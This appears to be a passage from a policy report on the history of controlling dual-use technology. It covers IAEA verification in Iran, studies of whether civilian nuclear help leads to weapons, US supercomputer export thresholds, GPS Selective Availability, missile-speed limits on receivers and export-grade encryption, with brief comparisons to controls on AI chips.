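The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is 440.9 kilograms. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that this figure dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and that the agency cannot determine the stock's current size, composition or location. If Iran still has all of it, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Almost eighteen months have passed, although the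 timeliness goal for such material is one month.

Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The plant may have been destroyed, but a surviving hall of a few hundred centrifuges would matter a great deal if Iran could feed it uranium already enriched to 60%, and very little if Iran had only natural uranium.

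Iran says it is refusing access because of security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, says Iran is legally obliged to grant it. Iran's explanation is convenient, since the refusal also conceals whatever remains of the stock. Still, Iran has been bombed twice and has some reason to fear that an enemy would use a list of its surviving equipment to choose targets. Vaynman and Volpe thought countries could tolerate nuclear inspections because the visits revealed little about their other weapons. That is less reassuring when an enemy wants to hit the nuclear sites themselves.

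Murphy reports that inspectors visited only one site in the latest quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Russia built the reactor there, supplies its fuel and has agreed to take the used fuel back. Iran has therefore been able to generate nuclear electricity at Bushehr without using its own enrichment plants, which are at the centre of the dispute.

### The statistical dispute over civilian help

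India, Iraq and Iran are the cases people remember, but they are a poor guide to how often civilian help leads to weapons. Researchers have studied this by comparing countries that received help with countries that did not, and their findings appear to conflict.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for assistance that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

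The IAEA gives its members technical aid as well as inspecting them. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, similarly found that countries that received the agency's aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found that the most sensitive transfers, such as enrichment technology and bomb designs, were an important cause of proliferation.

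These associations may arise partly because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for training and reactors. Fuhrmann's case studies of India and Pakistan help to trace how civilian assistance contributed to their weapons programmes, but both countries had strong reasons to want weapons anyway.

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek the bomb. The study covers 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year, and counts power reactors but not research reactors. Countries with a power reactor running had a 0.17% chance a year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.25% for other countries. When reactors under construction are also counted, the countries with reactors had the higher chance, at 0.51% a year against 0.20%.

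The second comparison rests on few cases, with about four weapons programmes begun in 780 country-years against about eleven in 5,418. Leaving out Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, weakens the association considerably. Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without the reactors. Once Miller accounts for this, a nuclear power programme raises the odds of seeking weapons by an estimated 40%, which is not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplies the same odds by about seven.

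Power programmes also did not clearly help countries to acquire the weapons they sought. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had a power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that sought them without one. These groups are so small that a single case can noticeably change the results. North Korea, counted here as having no power programme, briefly had power reactors under construction before its first test. Counting it as having one changes the success rates from about 44% with a programme and 38% without to 50% and about 29%.

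Miller argues that reactors bring useful knowledge and material, but also attract attention and give other countries something to threaten. The evidence on attention comes from 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of assessments of countries with power reactors, and in 52% of assessments of countries without them.

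Despite this large difference, the analysts were right only slightly more often about countries with power reactors. They overestimated 48% of those countries' programmes, compared with 15% of the others, so the reactors seem to have made them suspicious. Suspicion can still discourage a government from seeking a bomb. Countries that sought weapons while they had power programmes faced American sanctions in 29% of years, compared with 9% for countries that sought weapons without them.

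Taiwan shows how the threat of sanctions could work. It began a weapons programme and then, in the 1970s, a nuclear power programme that ran on American fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme within a few years. The United States could also threaten to withdraw aid and protection, so fuel was only part of the pressure.

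Sweden's power programme began as a way to obtain plutonium for weapons. Swedish planners later found it more economical to run reactors on enriched uranium from the United States, which came with inspections, and the power programme ended up making a bomb expensive. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa nevertheless acquired weapons while they had power programmes. The United States did not sanction France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities.

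The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different kinds of help. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They may have gained training and equipment without acquiring an industry that a fuel embargo could damage. Losing an IAEA training course does a government little harm compared with the crisis of losing the fuel for half its electricity. CIRUS, a research reactor, is also the kind of help that Fuhrmann counts and Miller leaves out.

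Civilian nuclear help can make a bomb technically easier to build, while dependence on a supplier gives a country more to lose politically by building one. Training and research reactors provide much of the technical help but create little dependence. Enrichment plants are worse still because they reduce that dependence. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, adds that offers of nuclear technology persuaded some countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a supplier that refused all help would have given up a way to get inspectors in.

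This reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because only about fifteen weapons programmes began in nearly half a century. Miller's results are compatible with power reactors having either no harmful effect or a moderate one. The political restraint also depends on who sells the fuel. By 2017 American companies had won only four export sales among the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia dominated the market. Miller points out that the main suppliers all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and that the United States can still threaten a country's trade and finance. But a country has less to fear from losing one supplier if it can turn to a less strict one.

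## Supercomputers: licensing by speed

Like nuclear inspectors, the American officials who controlled computer exports relied on a physical measurement, in this case the computer's speed. Civilians used fast computers to design cars and forecast the weather, and weapons designers used them to simulate nuclear explosions. A computer's speed didn't show how it would be used, so officials also had to ask who was buying it.

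### The 1996 thresholds

In 1991 the Commerce Department began to rate computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the rating from a machine's design, mainly the clock rate of its processors, instead of timing the machine on a real problem. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer rated above 195 MTOPS. By 1998 a personal computer with a Pentium II processor had a rating of about 408.

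In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, sets out the limits:

| Tier | Examples | Exporters needed a licence above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
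| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Virtual ban on all computers |

"Military buyers" here includes anyone working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. The civilian limit in tier 3 came from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They predicted that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too common to control by 1997, and thought machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had nevertheless set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS.

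The new rules removed most of the licensing work. Commerce approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. American firms exported 3,967 machines of at least 2,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997, but only 220 went to tier 3. An exporter selling a 5,000-MTOPS machine to a Chinese customer decided whether the customer was civilian, and therefore whether to apply for a licence. Some officials and people in the industry concluded that exporters did not know enough to make this judgement, especially about customers in China.

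### Unlicensed sales to Russia and China

In February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, announced that the ministry had bought several American supercomputers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller, Silicon Graphics, had no export licence. According to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998), the company's head said Russian officials had described the purpose as "environmental science". The company said it had not realised that its customer, a research institute for technical physics, was the laboratory under another name, but a directory that the Commerce Department had published for exporters in 1995 listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility.

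Press reports put the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS. At that speed, selling them without a licence was legal if the buyer was civilian and illegal if it was military. The speed rating was accurate, but it could not be used to determine which kind of buyer this was. As with the Soviet purchases under CoCom, much depended on how the customer described itself.

Russia also acquired IBM computers for Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, after Washington had refused to license such sales. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, counts 16 machines, while GAO counts 17. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States demanded the computers back, but after two years of talks it settled for having them moved to a new commercial computing centre in the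 same town. American officials also traced a Sun Microsystems computer to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence, and it went back to the United States in November 1997.

These are clear cases of leakage, and the United States might not have learned of the Chelyabinsk sale if Mikhailov had not boasted about it. But the military uplift to Russia was probably modest. Although Mikhailov said the machines were ten times faster than any Russia had had before, a June 1998 Department of Energy study concluded that Russia had less to gain from fast computers because it had already tested so many weapons. The computers could mainly make it more confident that its existing warheads would work. According to the study, China's nuclear programme stood to gain the most, particularly if a treaty stopped all nuclear testing.

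### What happened to 938 notified sales

Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sold a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a supposedly civilian buyer in tier 3. Commerce passed each notice to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

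GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) covers the 938 notices that exporters submitted between February 1998 and March 1999. The government let 828 sales go ahead without a licence, required licence applications for 101 and returned nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 applications, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision. It returned some because the exporter did not supply missing information within 30 days, and others because the exporter withdrew them, for instance after the customer cancelled. A returned application blocked the sale as a denial did unless the exporter reapplied, and very few did.

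About 9% of the notified sales therefore ended in a denied or returned application. This figure overstates the lost benefit somewhat, because some exporters sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead. It also doesn't show how many of the blocked buyers would have put the machines to military use. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers because it believed they had close ties to the army. Such ties are a reason for suspicion, but telephone companies that have them also serve civilian customers.

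GAO thought the notices were working. Its best evidence was that agencies objected to nine sales to buyers who had received fast computers without a licence before the law took effect. Commerce replied that these nine amounted to only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. The evidence is weaker still because four of the nine buyers were Indian, and the objections to them rested on sanctions the United States imposed after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. The other five cases do suggest that agencies could spot suspicious buyers whom exporters had accepted, although by then each of those buyers already had at least one computer.

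### Checks after delivery

The same law required a post-shipment verification, an end-use check after delivery, for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to tier 3. The visiting official noted the serial number, looked for upgrades if possible and asked who could use the machine remotely. The official also considered whether the site's security seemed excessive for a commercial business.

Such a visit could show that a computer was where it should be, but not what it had been calculating. A computer looks the same whether it is modelling a car crash or a warhead, and its owner can run one program during the visit and another that night. Officials from the American weapons laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was used for and that the visitors had no special training in computers. Experts could have searched the machine's internal records, but this would have been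 expensive and would have exposed the owner's other work.

Some licences allowed closer monitoring, including inspection of computer logs, visits at short notice and remote electronic monitoring. In 1998 Commerce officials said they no longer examined logs, had made no short-notice visits and did not monitor any computers remotely. Laboratory officials later told GAO that even remote monitoring could not distinguish one application from another.

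In the first year of the law, exporters reported 390 computers that required a visit. Commerce completed 104 visits and rated them all favourable. Another check, still unfinished when Commerce reported to Congress, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The visits could therefore uncover diversion, even if they could not detect misuse by the declared owner.

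China received 191 of the 390 computers, but American officials visited only one of them. China had refused all such visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when its trade ministry reached an arrangement with the Commerce Department. The arrangement did not cover the 105 computers that had already arrived since the law took effect. Another 82 were excluded because the arrangement required a Chinese end-user certificate for each computer, and Commerce did not make exporters obtain one until early 1999. Requests to visit the remaining three were pending. Commerce told GAO that asking to see the earlier machines would be futile.

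Even the computers that the arrangement did cover were hard to inspect. *Export Controls*, a GAO official's Senate testimony, gives the terms in a footnote (Johnson 2000). China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries carry out any check, and let American officials attend only by invitation. It allowed no checks more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer who planned to misuse one could wait until the checks ended.

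### Clusters and the rising threshold

The licensing rules treated each computer as a separate item, which was a poor way to limit computing power because engineers could combine ordinary computers into clusters. In a cluster, a fast network connects the computers, and software divides a large problem among them and combines the results. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, ten times the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in tier 3.

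According to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, connecting the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming. An Indian computing centre on the Entity List openly advertised its own system of clustered workstations.

Livermore estimated, however, that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. They were also harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling and data handling that a manufacturer's software would otherwise do. GAO noted that this mattered less in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems cannot be divided into parts that run at the same time, and some battlefield calculations need an answer too quickly for a cluster. A limit on single machines could still work for such military tasks, but the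 administration never identified which tasks these were.

MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of single machines. It ignored how quickly processors could fetch data from memory and exchange it with each other. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

Meanwhile the administration kept raising the limits. The civilian limit for tier 3 rose to 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999 and to 20,000 in February 2000. In August 2000 a single limit of 28,000 replaced the separate civilian and military ones. Officials chose 28,000 because manufacturers expected eight-processor computers of about 26,000 MTOPS to be on wide sale by early 2001. The limit rose again to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later, reportedly to allow exports of a popular 32-processor server.

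The civilian limit had therefore risen 27-fold in six years, and at each step officials had paid more attention to what the industry was about to sell than to what a foreign army might do with it. This was partly justified, because most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. A limit fixed at 7,000 would soon have required licences for ordinary office equipment.

GAO collected a dozen ideas for improving or replacing the system. One was to rate each computer by the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to. Another was to control the network equipment that connects clusters, but manufacturers all over the world made that equipment. The Pentagon was studying ways to make military software run only on authorised machines. Most of the officials and industry experts GAO consulted thought that any software worth controlling was already classified or closely held by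 its owners, and that commercial dual-use software could not be controlled.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of exporting countries that replaced CoCom, approved the next international measure, adjusted peak performance, which was still based on speed. It rates a computer by how many additions and multiplications it can do each second on numbers of at least 64 bits, in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson noted in January 2006 that the United States had not yet put the measure into its own regulations. The measure was closer to the arithmetic that scientific simulations use, but, as with the current thresholds for AI chips, regulators could not tell from it what a buyer would calculate.

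### Which military tasks needed which speed

In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer set out three conditions for a useful limit on computer exports. Some important military problems must be impossible to solve well without fast computers. A country of concern must have the skill to work on those problems. And the computers must have features that make control possible. The researchers concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", because few applications clearly met all three conditions.

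The government had little of the information it needed to apply this test. The Commerce and Defense Departments asked the 1995 Stanford team to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers, but the team found too little data to do so. The 1998 team asked the national security agencies again and received "few answers". Nuclear weapons were the exception. The Department of Energy's 1998 study found that India and Pakistan, which had just gained data from their nuclear tests, might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A country building its first simple bomb would need only personal computers.

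When President Clinton raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the law required a report to Congress on all significant military uses of computers up to that speed. The 1998 study had listed 172 such uses, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found only 22 in the president's report, which did not discuss how any of them would affect American security.

McLoughlin and Fergusson list the speeds of computers that supported military tasks. The table below compares some of them with the tier 3 limits.

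| Task | Computer speed (MTOPS) | Licence needed in 1996? | After August 2000? | After March 2002? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of a strike aircraft | 4,000–6,000 | Military buyers only | No | No |
| Modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 15,500–17,500 | Yes | No | No |
| Developing templates for automatic target recognition | From 24,000 | Yes | Not below 28,000 | Not below 190,000 |
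| Three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons | 46,000–76,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Processing sonar signals from towed arrays | From 120,000 | Yes | Yes | Not below 190,000 |

Suppose that a Chinese aircraft institute wanted to model turbulence in early 1999 and needed the equivalent of a 17,500-MTOPS machine, which it could not buy without a licence. If a cluster delivered only a third of its combined rating, the institute would need computers totalling 52,500 MTOPS. Eight machines of just under 7,000 MTOPS would be enough, but the seller would have to notify the government and describe the institute as civilian. The institute could instead connect 129 Pentium II personal computers, which required neither a licence nor a notice. By September 2000 it could buy the single fast machine without a licence, even if the institute belonged to the air force.

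The calculation is crude because a cluster's efficiency depends heavily on the problem. The table also lists the speeds American designers used, not the minimum they needed. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention that the F-22 fighter's designers used a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, while the table gives 4,000 to 6,000 for a later strike aircraft. A slower computer often means a longer wait or a less detailed model, so refusing a licence might delay a weapon or make it somewhat worse without preventing it.

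### Foreign rivals, skill and software

The computer industry complained that export controls handed sales to foreign competitors. Johnston quotes an estimate by the Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the controls remaining after 1993. The industry's favourite example was a Cray supercomputer that India wanted to buy in 1990. The deal collapsed after years of licence reviews, and India built its own supercomputer and offered it for sale. Supporters of the controls replied that the reviews had delayed Indian work on nuclear weapons, and that India would hardly have built its own machine if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere.

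GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) supports them on the second point. American companies dominated the world market, and their only global rivals were three Japanese firms. Two of these reported no sales to tier 3, and the third did not give figures by country. A German firm had made a few such sales. American exporters could not name any tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign company. China's own machines probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, while Russia was an estimated three to ten years behind the West. Foreign availability was therefore low, at least for complete computers above 2,000 MTOPS, so American refusals could have had some effect.

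But a foreign buyer could build a supercomputer with American parts instead of buying a complete one from a rival supplier. The Chinese and Indian machines already used American technology or processors, and the United States did not generally control exports of computer parts. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that American exports of computers and parts were helping to create foreign availability. Weak foreign competition made the controls more workable in principle, but American export policy removed much of that advantage.

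The Commerce Department made a different argument for relaxing the limits. It said computers were not a "choke point" for military production, because much military work could run on slower machines and a fast computer alone would not improve a country's arms industry. There is good evidence for the second point. Simulating a nuclear explosion reliably requires secret computer codes and data from real tests, which few countries have. Designing a submarine also takes specialised software and people who can judge whether the results make sense.

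GAO asked for the research behind Commerce's claim and received only the 1995 Stanford study. It also pointed out that the Pentagon considered fast computers important to modern warfare and to developing weapons of mass destruction. The president's report in August 2000 made a similar argument to Commerce's, that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 had little experience with military applications and were unlikely to use the machines effectively. But it acknowledged that Russia and China had shown they could use fast computers to develop submarines and advanced aircraft. Lack of skill may have limited the military uplift to most buyers, but it was much less of a limit for Russia and China, the two that worried Washington most.

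## Satellite navigation and encryption: weaker versions for civilians

Licences for fast computers depended on knowing who the buyer was. With satellite navigation and encryption, the United States tried a method that depended on this much less. It supplied a deliberately weakened version to most outsiders and kept the full one for its armed forces or its home market. Redesigning AI chips to fall under an export limit and removing particular abilities from AI models apply the same idea.

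### Selective Availability

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to find its distance from that satellite. With four satellites, it can work out its position and correct its own clock. The satellites send a civilian signal that anyone can use and an encrypted signal for the military.

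The designers of GPS expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap, according to *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress. In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that civilians get accuracy no better than 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon first set civilian accuracy at 500 metres, then changed it to 100 metres in 1983.

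A technique called Selective Availability produced the extra error. From 25 March 1990, the satellites varied the timing of their clocks, and they could also broadcast slightly false orbits. A clock error of 100 nanoseconds makes a satellite seem about 30 metres nearer or farther than it is, because light travels that far in that time. Military receivers held a cryptographic key that let them remove the error.

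The table gives the radius within which about 95% of positions should fall. The measured figures come from *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, which compares data from one station in Kentucky on a day just before the policy ended and a day just after.

| Signal | Official accuracy | Measured in May 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian, with Selective Availability | 100 m | 45.0 m |
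| Civilian, without it | 20–30 m | 6.3 m |
| Military | 21 m | – |
| Civilian, with Coast Guard corrections | Better than 10 m | – |

The Pentagon switched off the added error during the 1991 Gulf War and the first operations in Haiti because it did not have enough military receivers, and American troops were using the civilian signal too. The United States therefore gave up the policy's intended protection in the first large war after the policy began.

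### How corrections removed the error

A ground station at a precisely surveyed point can measure the error. Suppose an altered clock makes a satellite seem 60 metres too far away. The station can calculate the true distance from its own position and the satellite's, then broadcast a correction of minus 60 metres. A nearby ship applies the same correction to its own measurement. This method, called differential GPS, works without the military key because a clock error affects every receiver in the area equally.

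False orbits were somewhat harder to correct, because the error they cause depends on where the receiver is. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Differential Global Positioning System (DGPS)* (1999) puts accuracy at about half a metre close to a station, worsening by up to a metre for every 150 kilometres of distance. Stations also had to send corrections often because the clocks kept changing. The National Research Council calculated that without Selective Availability, a clock correction would stay accurate to within 20 centimetres for about 22 minutes.

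American civilian agencies did much to spread the technique, broadcasting corrections for the error that the Pentagon was adding. The U.S. Coast Guard's *DGPS Development History* describes a 1987 trial that made civilian GPS accurate to within 10 metres, three years before the Pentagon introduced the error. Marine Link's *USCG DGPS Navigation Service* dates the first continuous public broadcast in the United States to 15 August 1990, from Montauk Point in New York, less than five months after Selective Availability began. The Coast Guard declared its coastal network operational in 1996, and the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers planned their own networks.

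The Coast Guard wanted to make navigation safer, not to defeat the Pentagon. Ships entering a harbour needed accuracy of 8 to 20 metres, which even the military signal did not officially provide. The Coast Guard expected its network to halve the number of navigation-related groundings and collisions, so withholding the corrections would have meant more accidents.

Pentagon officials still thought the added error was useful. They argued that an enemy would probably use the plain civilian signal because it was easier, and that American forces could jam or destroy local correction stations. The National Research Council replied that a station was cheap, took less than an hour to install and could broadcast in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. Any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could presumably manage this. The Council conceded that adversaries might not yet be doing so, and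 based its case on what they could do rather than on any known attack. Even with the added error, the civilian signal was accurate to 100 metres, which was enough to terrorise a city, and GLONASS, the Russian equivalent of GPS, had no added error.

The Council recommended ending the degradation at once and jamming the civilian signal in war zones instead. Military receivers generally locked on to the civilian signal first and used it to find the military one, so jamming would require new receivers that could find the military signal directly.

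President Clinton committed the government in 1996 to ending Selective Availability within ten years, and ended it on 1 May 2000. According to threat assessments cited in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), this would have "minimal impact on national security". The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals in a single region, whereas Selective Availability degraded the signal worldwide.

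The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than four million users, whose existing receivers became about ten times more accurate overnight when the degradation ended. Emergency crews could tell which side of a motorway a caller was on, and haulage firms could track lorries without correction equipment. Degrading the signal had also made foreign governments reluctant to rely on GPS, according to another study that Lopez reported in 1995. In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, and the Coast Guard later planned to switch off its last correction broadcasts in 2020 because plain GPS was accurate enough.

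### Speed and altitude limits on receivers

A different control on GPS has lasted much longer. Many countries restrict the export of receivers that work at the speeds of a ballistic missile. They coordinate these rules through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of states that limits missile exports. According to the MTCR Handbook's *Avionics*, the older rule covered receivers that worked both above 515 metres per second and above an altitude of 18 kilometres. The MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) drops the altitude limit and covers airborne receivers that work above 600 metres per second.

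A rough calculation shows why speed is a good signal here. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If it leaves its engines behind at speed *v*, and one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its greatest range is:

*R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared

At 600 metres per second the range is about 37 kilometres. The regime focuses mainly on missiles that can travel at least 300 kilometres, which need roughly 1,700 metres per second. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second. A manufacturer can therefore make a receiver stop reporting its position above the limit without motorists, farmers or airline pilots noticing.

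The limits do affect some civilians. Weather balloons are slow but rise above 30 kilometres, and some manufacturers wrote the old rule into their receivers so that passing either the altitude limit or the speed limit shuts them off. Satellites travel far above the speed limit, and their makers may need a licence for a receiver. Kim (2022), in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, notes that American firms can ship space receivers to 37 allies under a licence exception. Ordinary commercial receivers face only light controls. These burdens are small compared with making every user's position less accurate.

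The limit has also remained useful as electronics improved. Officials had to keep raising the supercomputer threshold as computers improved, but a missile still has to reach the same speed to cover the same distance. Receivers have become cheaper and smaller, but cars still travel far below 600 metres per second.

Its effect on missile programmes is harder to judge. The speed limit does nothing against cruise missiles and most drones, which fly no faster than airliners and, according to the handbook, use commercially available receivers. Separate clauses cover receivers designed or modified for missiles, and those with military decryption or special protection against jamming, but a drone maker can buy an ordinary receiver instead. The limit is also a few lines of code inside a chip, so an inspector cannot see it from outside and a skilled engineer could build a receiver without it. A ballistic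 missile can also fly without GPS, using gyroscopes, though less accurately. The limit's main merit is that it probably obstructs the least capable missile builders most, while hardly affecting anyone else.

### Key length as a threshold

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *k* bits has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values. An attacker who knows no better method has to try them one by one (a brute-force search), so each added bit doubles the work.

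Until the end of 1996, American law classed most encryption as a munition. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys, while Americans could buy the same programs with 128-bit keys. In 1997 it began to let firms export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys, and it dropped that condition at the end of 1998. Officials could check a product's key length from its design, as they could check a computer's speed.

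In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try every key. On average it would find the right one in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
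| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> years |

Ordinary computers were enough to break the weakest keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so if computers double in speed every 18 months, it would take about 24 years before attackers could break keys at the higher export limit, 16 bits longer, as quickly as those at the lower one. The limits were presumably low enough for American intelligence to read foreign traffic, but they also let others with enough computing power read it.

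Longer keys add almost no burden for users, so foreign firms could easily supply strong encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The methods were also public. When the US government restricted the export of the email encryption program PGP, its makers printed the source code in books, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. Foreign armies had no reason to rely on 40-bit American products, whose users were mostly shoppers and businesses using whatever encryption came with their software.

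### Exceptions for banks and copies of keys

The US government was more lenient with banks, which were already regulated and kept records that investigators could demand. It had long licensed 56-bit encryption for them, and in 1997 it began to approve longer keys for online banking abroad. Netscape and Microsoft shipped export browsers whose strong encryption stayed off until an approved bank's website presented a special certificate. A customer in Paris could then use 128-bit encryption with the bank, but still only 40-bit encryption when buying from an online bookshop.

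This control was more precise than giving everyone weak encryption, and it preserved a valuable civilian use. It was also easy to defeat, because the strong encryption was already on the customer's computer. Fortify, a free program from Australia, switched it on for every website that supported it.

Key escrow was an attempt to avoid choosing between weak and strong encryption. Users would get strong encryption, and the government would have access to a copy of the key. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit cipher. Each chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. During a call, the chip would send the key for that conversation, encrypted so that only someone with both halves of the chip's key could unlock it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would ask the agencies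 for the halves and decode the call.

In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), AT&T researcher Matt Blaze described a flaw he had found. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to confirm that the chip had sent the information police needed. A user could try random values until a false one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The two users could then talk securely while the police received nothing useful.

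Engineers could have lengthened the checksum, but the commercial problem was harder to fix. Foreign buyers had little reason to choose a telephone whose keys the American government held, and criminals could use something else. Lotus tried a compromise in the international edition of its Notes software, which used 64-bit keys but gave 24 of the bits, in encrypted form, to the National Security Agency. The agency had to search only 40 bits, while other attackers had to search all 64. Such a scheme gives American intelligence an advantage over other attackers, but it doesn't distinguish military messages from civilian ones.

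No limit on key length could have separated military from civilian uses of encryption, because a general's orders and a hospital's records need the same secrecy. Satellite navigation has a dividing line at 600 metres per second, a speed that armies must exceed and civilians almost never reach, but encryption has no equivalent. Officials could not weaken encryption for armies without also weakening it for civilians. In January 2000 the government largely gave up trying. Firms could then export encryption of any key length to private users in most countries after a technical review, though exports to embargoed states were still banned and sales to foreign governments faced more restrictions.

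### FREAK and Logjam

The weak ciphers stayed in use long after the rules that had produced them ended. Website operators had supported export-grade encryption so that foreign browsers could connect, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers discovered two ways for an attacker between a browser and a website to force both to use the weak encryption.

The attacks targeted the keys that a browser and website use to agree on a shared secret. Export rules had limited these keys to 512 bits. They are longer than the keys in the table because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts to break them instead of trying every value. By 2015, anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key, one common type, in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing.

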